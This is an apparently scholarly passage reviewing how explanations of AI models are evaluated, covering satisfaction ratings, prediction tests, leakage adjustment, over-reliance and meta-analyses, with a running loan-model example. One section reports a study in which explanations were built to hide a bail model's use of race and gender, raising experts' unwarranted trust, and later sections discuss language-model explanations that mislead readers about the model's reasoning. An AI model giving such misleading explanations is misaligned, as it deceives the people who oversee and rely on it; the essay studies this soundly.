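Bob can judge better than anyone else whether he is satisfied, but not whether he understands. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things, and then tested them. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote out step by step how each one works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

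People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after they had tried to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A general loss of confidence after a difficult task can't explain the whole effect, because people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Part of the reason may be that "how it works" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. People who know how to operate a device may therefore believe they know its mechanism. The first item on Hoffman's scale is about understanding how the system works, so a loan officer who knows which button to press might sincerely give it a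 5.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding of something after watching someone explain it.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion with AI explanations in 2021. They showed participants scores from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, in a spreadsheet-like layout. Each explanation covered one output, and participants, who had no technical training, had to work out from several explanations how the model behaved in general. The researchers ran a moderated study with 40 participants and another study with 107 crowd workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined that understanding. A loan officer who has read 20 letters about high debts could similarly lose confidence when asked what the model does with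 an applicant who has high debts but very old accounts.

Researchers still treat such ratings as if they were test results. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) used the causability scale and found that participants with explanations agreed slightly more that the explanations had helped them understand causality. This shows only that participants thought the explanations helped, but the paper takes it to suggest that their understanding of causality improved.

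### Misleading explanations that raise trust

Trust ratings have a further problem, because more trust is not always better. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but left out race and gender. Domain experts who saw these explanations were far more willing to trust the model than experts who were shown that it used race and gender.

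This is possible because other inputs can stand in for the ones an explanation leaves out. Suppose a loan model rejects every applicant of a certain religion. Of these applicants, 95% have savings at the same credit union, and almost no other applicants do. A rule that mentions only the credit union would reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions. A loan officer might find the rule odd, but she would not learn from it that the model discriminates by religion.

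If Lakkaraju and Bastani had judged their explanations by trust ratings alone, the misleading ones would have ranked highest. The experts had no access to the model and judged it reasonably from what they saw. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. To test whether explanations do this, a researcher needs at least one model that deserves trust and one that doesn't, and must check whether the explanations raise trust in the first and lower it in the second.

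### In defence of ratings

Ratings are useful because people who dislike an explanation may stop reading it or switch the system off, and then the explanation won't help them, however faithful it is. A hospital that wants radiologists to keep a heatmap on their screens has good reason to ask whether they find it annoying. Their answers won't show whether they will keep using it, but the hospital can ask before it buys the system.

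Ratings are also a cheap way to find bad wording. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. Some participants in Naveed and colleagues' study complained that the written explanations were wordy or repetitive, and several proposed adding a few highlighted words. A designer can act on such comments the same day, before spending money on a larger experiment.

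People can rate the parts of an explanation before anyone builds the model. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each input in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on the physical signs of smoking. They then kept the five inputs that people found easiest to understand out of the ten most useful for prediction. A bank could use ratings like these to avoid terms such as "consolidated risk marker" in its letter to Bob. These ratings are also self-reports, but people are probably right when they say they don't know what a term means. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested the resulting explanations on users.

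Hoffman and colleagues intended satisfaction to be measured alongside other outcomes. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of their work, also covers methods for assessing what users know about the system, whether they trust it appropriately, and how well people and the system perform together. Many later studies used only the satisfaction questionnaire, which is the easiest part to copy.

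A rating is the right measure when the claim is about what people feel or prefer. If the bank has two letters that describe the model equally faithfully and wants to send the one that applicants find clearer or more respectful, it only needs to make applicants choose between them. If it wants to know whether applicants feel fairly treated, it has to ask them. But if it claims that Bob now understands the model, it should ask him what the model would do with a different application.

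## Asking people to predict what the model will do

If a loan officer can predict what the bank's model will do with applications she has never seen, she has learned something about the model, regardless of how well she says she understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this kind of prediction task forward simulation. It is hard to run well because people can predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

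### How a prediction test works

Suppose the bank wants to know whether feature attributions teach loan officers how its model behaves. During training, each officer looks at an application, predicts whether the model will approve it, and then sees what the model did. After 20 applications, she predicts the model's decisions on 20 new ones without feedback. Feedback during this test would keep teaching her about the model, so her score would no longer show what she had learned in training.

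The bank randomly assigns officers to two groups. During training, one group sees applications and decisions with attributions, and the other sees the same applications and decisions without them. The bank needs this comparison because people can learn a lot from decisions alone. If the officers with attributions predict 74% of the test decisions correctly and the others predict 66%, the explanations account for a gain of 8 percentage points. Guessing would get 50% right, so most of the first group's 24-point gain over guessing is due to the examples.

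Officers score points for matching the model, but one who knows about lending may do well just by judging the applicants herself. If the model is right about 90% of applicants, an officer who always knew who would repay could score 90% without knowing anything about the model. Researchers can prevent this by choosing test applications so that the model is wrong about half of them, which would lower that officer's score to 50%.

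### When the explanation gives away the answer

The officers in this example don't see attributions during the test, because otherwise they could add up the positive and negative numbers to get the decision without learning anything about the next applicant. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical method whose explanations only encode the model's output. People could use them to predict perfectly without understanding how the model works. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) lists three earlier studies that made the mistake of testing people on the same items the explanations were about.

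Hiding the explanations works if people can draw general lessons from a set of them. But to find out whether a particular written explanation supports a particular output, researchers have to show people that explanation when they predict. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) leaves the explanation in view and corrects for leakage afterwards.

Their method needs three predictions of each output, one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. If an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks. Its effect is +1 if the observer is right with the explanation and input but wrong with only the input, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if the explanation makes no difference. The researchers average the effects separately for non-leaking explanations (LAS<sub>0</sub>) and leaking ones (LAS<sub>1</sub>),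 and then take the midpoint:

LAS = ½ (LAS<sub>0</sub> + LAS<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations give away the output and raise accuracy by 0.25, while the other 20 lower it by 0.10. The raw gain is

(80 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.18

and the adjusted gain is

(0.25 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.075

The raw figure mostly reflects the 80 explanations that revealed the answer. The adjusted figure gives each of the other 20 four times as much weight as each of those 80, so the harm the 20 do is visible.

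Adjusting for leaked answers and for outputs the observer could have predicted without an explanation can change which explanations look best. Hase and colleagues tested several methods of generating explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. With explanations from one method, the observer predicted 92.3% of the outputs, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the generated explanations scored −1.3 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, and the human ones scored 14.7. Those two factors had accounted for the observer's success with the generated explanations.

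Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in one of their datasets leak, and 97% in the other. An explanation such as "We rejected you because your debts are too high" gives away the decision but is still informative. However, when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, so a few odd items can change it a lot. The test for leakage is also crude when there are few possible outputs. If the only outputs are "approve" and "reject", an observer who learned nothing from the explanations would still guess right half the time, so half of the explanations would count as leaking.

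The observer in most of this work was a language model, T5. To check it, three of the researchers took its place for 600 items. T5 had predicted the output only with the explanation's help in 159 of these. The same was true of the researchers in just 50 of those 159, often because they could predict the output from the input alone. The team also asked crowd workers to rate explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so raters may partly be rewarding explanations for repeating the output.

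### Odd words, alien diets and apartment prices

In the earliest of these tests, participants judged part of the model directly, without seeing explanations. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested topic models, in which each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Participants saw six words in random order. Five were the most probable words in a topic, and the sixth was an intruder, improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people can spot "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Eight people judged each topic, and its score was the share who found the intruder. In a topic about politics, seven of the eight mistakenly chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's five most probable words.

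In a second task, participants read the title and opening of an article and picked the one topic out of four that the model had not assigned to it. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles. Participants did worst on both tasks with the kind that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents. Researchers had been choosing models by how well they predicted unseen documents and assuming that the topics would make sense.

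Participants succeed at this test by knowing what words mean, so a high score shows that the model groups words as people do. A model that used an unfamiliar but sensible grouping would score badly, even if people could have learned it from a short explanation.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked questions about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The team included Doshi-Velez and Kim, and tested their earlier guess that explanations become harder to understand as the number of cognitive chunks grows. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited an alien in particular circumstances. They then recommended a food or medicine, checked someone else's recommendation, or said whether a change in circumstances would affect the answer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control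 their length and structure. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't pause for too long.

Each new concept defined in the rules added about six seconds to the time participants took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Participants were faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it occurred than when the rules named it and defined it separately. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. In most of the experiments, participants made significantly more errors on questions about changed circumstances than on the recommendation task.

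*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compares simple and complex models in a more familiar setting, apartment prices in New York. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same for everyone. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones.

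As the team had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors when predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than those who saw no formula, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. Both results held in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. When people made their own price estimates, those with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely in cases where doing so would have helped them. Seeing a formula also made people less likely to correct the model's large overestimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

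Both the alien rules and the visible formulas contained the answer, so these experiments measured how easily people could work it out. That is the right measure if a loan officer will have the rules in front of her, but it doesn't show what she would remember about the model without them.

### Do heatmaps and rules teach people the model?

Hase and Bansal gave participants explanations only for the examples they studied before the test, not for the test inputs. They trained neural networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The 32 participants were students with some training in computing or statistics. Each studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the test. The model misclassified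 half of the test inputs.

The team compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and lists its weights. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same output. The third method shows a similar past example, the fourth shows a series of edits that would change the output, and the fifth combines all of these. None clearly improved participants' accuracy in forward simulation. They were right about 70% of the time before seeing explanations, and the estimated changes ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 percentage points, with margins of error of around 10 points.

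When the team combined forward simulation with a counterfactual test, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on the census records by 11.3 points (± 8.8). This was one of two statistically significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons. About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so the result needs replication.

Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice could also account for part of any gain. Colin and colleagues criticised this aspect of the design and assigned each person to a single condition instead. They also let participants look back at the training examples during the test, because some of Hase and Bansal's students had found the examples hard to remember. The new experiment had three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. Explanations appeared only in training. The score for an explanation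 method is a ratio:

Utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people and analysed data from 723 of them in three main experiments, which compared six kinds of heatmap. The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

| What the model classified | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with the best heatmaps | Utility |
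|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

The first model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A heatmap that highlights snow makes this easy to see, and participants who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps could apply what they learned to new pictures. Grad-CAM was less useful for leaves. Saliency, a simple method, was among the best for leaves but among the worst for huskies, so a method's ranking on one task is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

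No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. If the ears are highlighted in pictures of both species, participants still don't know whether the model responded to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This is only a correlation, and it depends heavily on one dataset in which every method failed.

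They also scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked as important and measuring how far the model's output fell. Higher faithfulness did not correlate with higher utility, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. But the six methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked and how complex they were, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

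### Changing the input

In their version of counterfactual simulation, Hase and Bansal edited each input and asked participants to predict the new output. Half of the edits left the output unchanged. The explanation could stay in view without directly giving away the answer, because it was about the original input. The study's other significant result was that explanations based on similar past examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points from about 63%, with a margin of error of 8.6.

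In one item, the model had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited review replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" the largest weights, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Five out of six answers were right when participants saw LIME's explanation or a similar example, compared with three out of six before. In another item, Anchor's explanation for a positive output was the single word "bittersweet". The edit changed that word to "teary", so Anchor's rule no longer applied and couldn't help participants predict the new output. An explanation can identify part of an input that is enough to produce an output without showing whether the output would change if that part were removed.

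Language models' written explanations are well suited to this test because they often state a general reason. Suppose a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The example comes from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), which builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023).

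*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) uses two measures. Precision is how often the model's output matches what people infer from the explanation. Generality is how varied the inputs are for which the explanation supports an inference. Both are necessary. If a loan model's explanation for rejecting Bob were "I reject everyone whose details are exactly Bob's", its precision would be perfect, but nobody could use it to predict another decision. The paper reports that the explanations it tested often misled people, and that precision did not correlate with plausibility. Training a model to write explanations people like therefore wouldn't guarantee that they became more precise.

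A reader who saw Claude Sonnet 4 attribute a rejection to an applicant's debts would expect the same decision if only the applicant's religion changed. The test would therefore show that the explanation was misleading, but only if the researchers included a case with a different religion. If they varied only income and debts, the explanation might still score well.

Predicting a model's output is harder when the output is text. Given the explanation that a model's summaries include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article on the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not the summary's exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* points out that many different outputs fit the same explanation, so an exact match is the wrong standard. Researchers have to score statements about the content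 instead, and some of those are too easy to predict. Almost anyone would expect a summary of that article to mention the ceremony, even without the explanation, so a comparison group is as important here as it is for loan decisions.

### How accurate does an explanation have to be?

Comparisons between explanation methods can't show how much an explanation's accuracy matters, because the methods differ in other ways too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the accuracy. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict how an AI would classify jagged curves. Each curve had one feature that determined its class, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve as important but didn't indicate whether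 the feature was a peak or a valley, so it didn't give away the answer.

The researchers set the classification rule themselves instead of using a real AI model, so they knew which part of each curve determined its class. They shifted the heatmap's highlighting sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region, with a separate group of participants for each level. Everyone completed 20 training trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it, and the heatmap stayed on screen throughout. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

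| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a fall in accuracy of .10, or two more errors in 20 trials, would be large enough to matter. Accuracy was .146 lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, and .165 lower at 55%. Both falls were statistically significant, as was the fall of .081 between 85% and 70%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. The estimated fall was .066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of .148 to a rise of .017, so the true effect could be zero or well over two errors. Many real explanation methods may differ in correctness by about this much, and the experiment doesn't show whether such differences affect users.

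Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of .10. They interpret this as a sign of a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop helping. A simpler reading is that accuracy was already close to chance. Guessing scores .50 and the 70% group scored .544, so a further fall of .10 would have put people below chance. The averages fit a steady decline to the level of guessing equally well.

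Results also varied widely between people. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Inaccurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the highlighting and not the curve beneath it. They may not have realised they were supposed to look at the curve.

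Every group had a heatmap, so the study can't show how much even a perfect heatmap helps compared with none. It also can't show whether the 55% heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

Participants in the curve experiment also rated the explanations on five statements from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. Averaged across the groups, the correlations between the ratings ranged from .65 to .83, but their correlations with participants' accuracy were no higher than .24. The correlations with accuracy were somewhat higher with perfect heatmaps, between .28 and .43, but outside an experiment users can't tell whether an explanation is perfect. In the other groups, most were near zero. Among people with 55% heatmaps, who on average did barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Hase and Bansal had similarly found no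 evidence that students who gave an explanation a higher rating made better predictions with it.

### Is predicting the same as understanding?

Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, such as a general trend in the curve, and two reported none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to associate a shape under the highlighting with a class without understanding the rule. Others may have understood it but struggled to put it into words. The answers were short and sometimes hard to classify, and the two people who coded them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

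A loan officer could predict most of a model's decisions while misunderstanding how it makes them. Suppose the model rejects everyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. If 90% of those applicants rent their homes and 90% of the others own theirs, an officer who believes that the model rejects renters will be right about 90% of ordinary test applications. To find out what she has learned, the bank has to include homeowners with high debts and renters with low ones, and she will get nearly all of those wrong.

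People can also use what they already know about the task. Test items on which the model is often wrong stop them from succeeding simply by knowing the right answers, but a loan officer may still correctly assume that any loan model penalises missed payments. A comparison group makes the same assumption, so comparing the two groups should cancel out its effect. Invented tasks about aliens or jagged curves make this knowledge useless, but they can't show how explanations work for a radiologist, whose expertise might make up for a poor heatmap or help her get more out of a good one.

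Someone can also understand a model but fail to predict its output. A participant who saw the eight-feature formula for apartment prices might have been able to explain exactly how the model worked, but still made a large error because she couldn't do the arithmetic in her head.

Baer and colleagues answer these objections with an account by Speith and colleagues, who treat understanding as a set of abilities that includes prediction. Being able to predict a model is some evidence of understanding it, but no single ability amounts to full understanding. On this view, the nine people who predicted well but described the wrong pattern had one ability and lacked another, so their results don't show that the test failed.

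This reply is reasonable, and it fits the view of understanding that Trout and de Regt share despite their disagreement. But it doesn't justify reporting a prediction score as "understanding" without qualification. Researchers also still have to decide which abilities to test, which depends on what the explanation is for. Bob, who wants to reapply, has to predict what the model would do if he paid off a loan, and may not need to know why. An auditor has to name the feature that drives the decisions, because an officer who predicts 90% of them from home ownership, when a different feature drives them, would send her looking for the wrong fault.

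## Measuring the decisions people make with explanations

If a bank bought a model to help a loan officer choose borrowers, the most direct test of an explanation is whether she chooses better with the explanation than without it. Testing whether she can predict the model's outputs is less direct, because she could predict them perfectly and still lend to the wrong people.

The test needs three groups: officers who decide alone, officers who also see the model's advice, and officers who see the advice with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in results between the last two groups. Some researchers leave out the advice-only group. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study by Scott Lundberg and colleagues. Five anaesthetists used records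 of past operations to judge whether patients would run short of oxygen, and they did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with no model. But they never saw the predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

### Why overall accuracy can hide harm

Suppose the officers decide on 100 applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 and wrong for 20. The officers can only approve or reject, so one who goes against wrong advice is always correct. The counts below are invented.

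| | Right when the advice is right (of 80) | Right when the advice is wrong (of 20) | Right overall | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 60 | 14 | 74 | – |
| With advice | 68 | 10 | 78 | 50% |
| With advice and explanation | 73 | 5 | 78 | 75% |

The last column is over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong recommendations that people accept. With the explanation, overall accuracy stays at 78%, but over-reliance rises from 50% to 75%. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

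Officers who accepted the model's mistakes would probably have made some of those errors without any advice, because officers working alone got six of the same 20 applications wrong.

The tie at 78% also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the officers responded the same way but the advice was wrong for 40 applications out of 100, they would get 71 right with advice alone and 65 with the explanation. If it was wrong for 10, the explanation would raise their score from about 82 to 85. A researcher can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing the test cases.

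### Judging the fat on a plate

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction test with a decision test, using the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. As an explanation, participants saw either four photographs of plates the AI had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Both kinds of explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, the similar plates showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

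In the first experiment, 183 people were told each plate's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Everyone saw examples for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. They predicted 64% of the decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. When asked which AI they would prefer if they had to judge the fat content of food, 62% chose the one that gave examples.

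In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. The overall score for each kind of explanation is calculated from its scores for right and wrong advice.

| What participants saw | Participants | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | .46 | – | – |
| Advice only | 19 | .68 | – | – |
| Advice with examples | 65 | .74 | .78 | .63 |
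| Advice with ingredient lists | the same 65 | .73 | .81 | .48 |

This time 63% of people preferred the AI that gave ingredient lists, and 68% found it more helpful, but people were much better at overruling wrong advice when the AI gave examples instead. If the bank had chosen between these explanations by asking its officers which they preferred, it would have picked the one with which people missed more of the AI's mistakes.

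Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but when they make their own decision they can accept the advice and ignore the explanation. In the prediction experiment, participants said the ingredient lists took more thought. In the decision experiment, participants may have skipped thinking the lists through and taken them as a sign that the AI was competent.

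### How much the reversal shows

The reversal in preferences is unlikely to be due to chance, since the share that preferred examples fell from 62% of 183 people to about 37% of 65, a large drop for samples of this size. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both experiments and report the same main results. But the experiments differed in more than the task. In the decision experiment, the explanations also stated the AI's recommendation, and participants didn't know the true fat content.

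The evidence that prediction tests mislead is weaker for accuracy than for preferences. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either experiment, so the prediction test's result was correct on that measure. But it missed the advantage of examples when the AI was wrong. The evidence for that advantage comes from 65 people, who each saw three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation if the errors were arranged as in the first experiment. Two kinds of explanation also allow only one comparison, so researchers would have to run both tests on many kinds to find out whether prediction scores generally track decision scores.

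The benefit of having any explanation (.74 with, .68 without) is also less certain than the reported *p* = .02 suggests. The test's degrees of freedom show that it treated 2,016 answers as independent, but they came from only 84 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Only 19 people saw advice without explanations.

In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying behaviour, changed the behaviour being studied. This is plausible, but the participants were also mostly graduate students instead of online workers, which might explain the difference. The result could also be due to chance, since even if people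 in general were evenly divided, at least eight out of 11 would prefer the examples about one time in nine.

The participants who worked alone did no better than guessing, which makes the results harder to apply to experts. Someone who knew nothing about food and accepted every recommendation would have scored .75, slightly more than the people who had explanations.

### When people are as good as the AI

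*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in eight earlier studies, including the one on food. Explanations seemed to help, but the AI alone would have done better than people using it. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI.

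They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The team recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 per condition after screening. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always following the AI.

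Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. This makes it harder to show a benefit from explanations, but it is the right comparison if, as Hullman and colleagues argue, people need to know how likely a prediction is to be correct. With advice and confidence, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% alone and 84% for the AI. People evidently caught some of the AI's mistakes and used its advice to avoid some of their own. When they also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, their accuracy was 88%. No explanation significantly improved on advice and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

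For beer reviews and logic questions, as in the invented loan figures, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

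The logic explanations show why a well-written explanation can do harm. No automatic method produced usable explanations, so the researchers condensed those for the correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong answers. So when the AI was wrong, participants read a well-written argument for a wrong answer.

The team also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave arguments for only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and for the two most likely answers when it was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

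### When checking is easier than deciding

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right. In their view, earlier explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a written argument about a logic question may take as long to assess as the question takes to answer. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

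Five experiments tested this by having a total of 731 people solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one. The number of exits matters for measuring over-reliance because someone guessing at random would agree with a quarter of the wrong advice when there are four exits, but half of it when there are two. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in a pilot.

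The explanation was a line showing the AI's route through the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line did not measurably change over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that large takes much longer than following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

Another experiment gave the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". People over-relied on the AI more than they did with the drawn line, and no less than with no explanation. The two explanations contained the same information about the AI's answer, so the difference must come from how hard they were to use. When the researchers used blue for the part of the line beyond the wall, nobody accepted a wrong recommendation, but only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer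 earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but explanations make it unusually easy to check an answer in a maze. People can see whether the suggested route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. With a feature attribution for Bob's loan, an officer can confirm that his debts are 45% of his income, but the explanation doesn't show whether he would have repaid. The simulated AI also never gave a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, whereas language models can.

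### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

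People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments the paper describes, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds and reached 90% with the AI's help. They were only 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

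Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, so they suggest that researchers might give less attention to explanations. That goes further than the evidence, because the two groups of experiments may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A more informative analysis would measure the difference between advice alone and advice with an explanation within each experiment, then pool those differences. An average near zero could also combine cases where explanations helped, like the large mazes, with cases where they did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of explanations may depend on other factors and that there were too few studies to tell.

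A newer analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. The main results are similar to the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

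This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (*p* = .002). That is the first encouraging average for explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments in which the AI explained its answers may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Both meta-analyses also pool measures of overall performance, including accuracy, speed and quality, so neither shows whether explanations make people accept more wrong advice.

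### Fraud analysts at work

Few experiments test professionals on tasks from their own jobs. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review real purchases from an online shop. The analysts saw the purchase details alone, the details with a model's risk score, or the details with the score and an explanation from one of three feature attribution methods.

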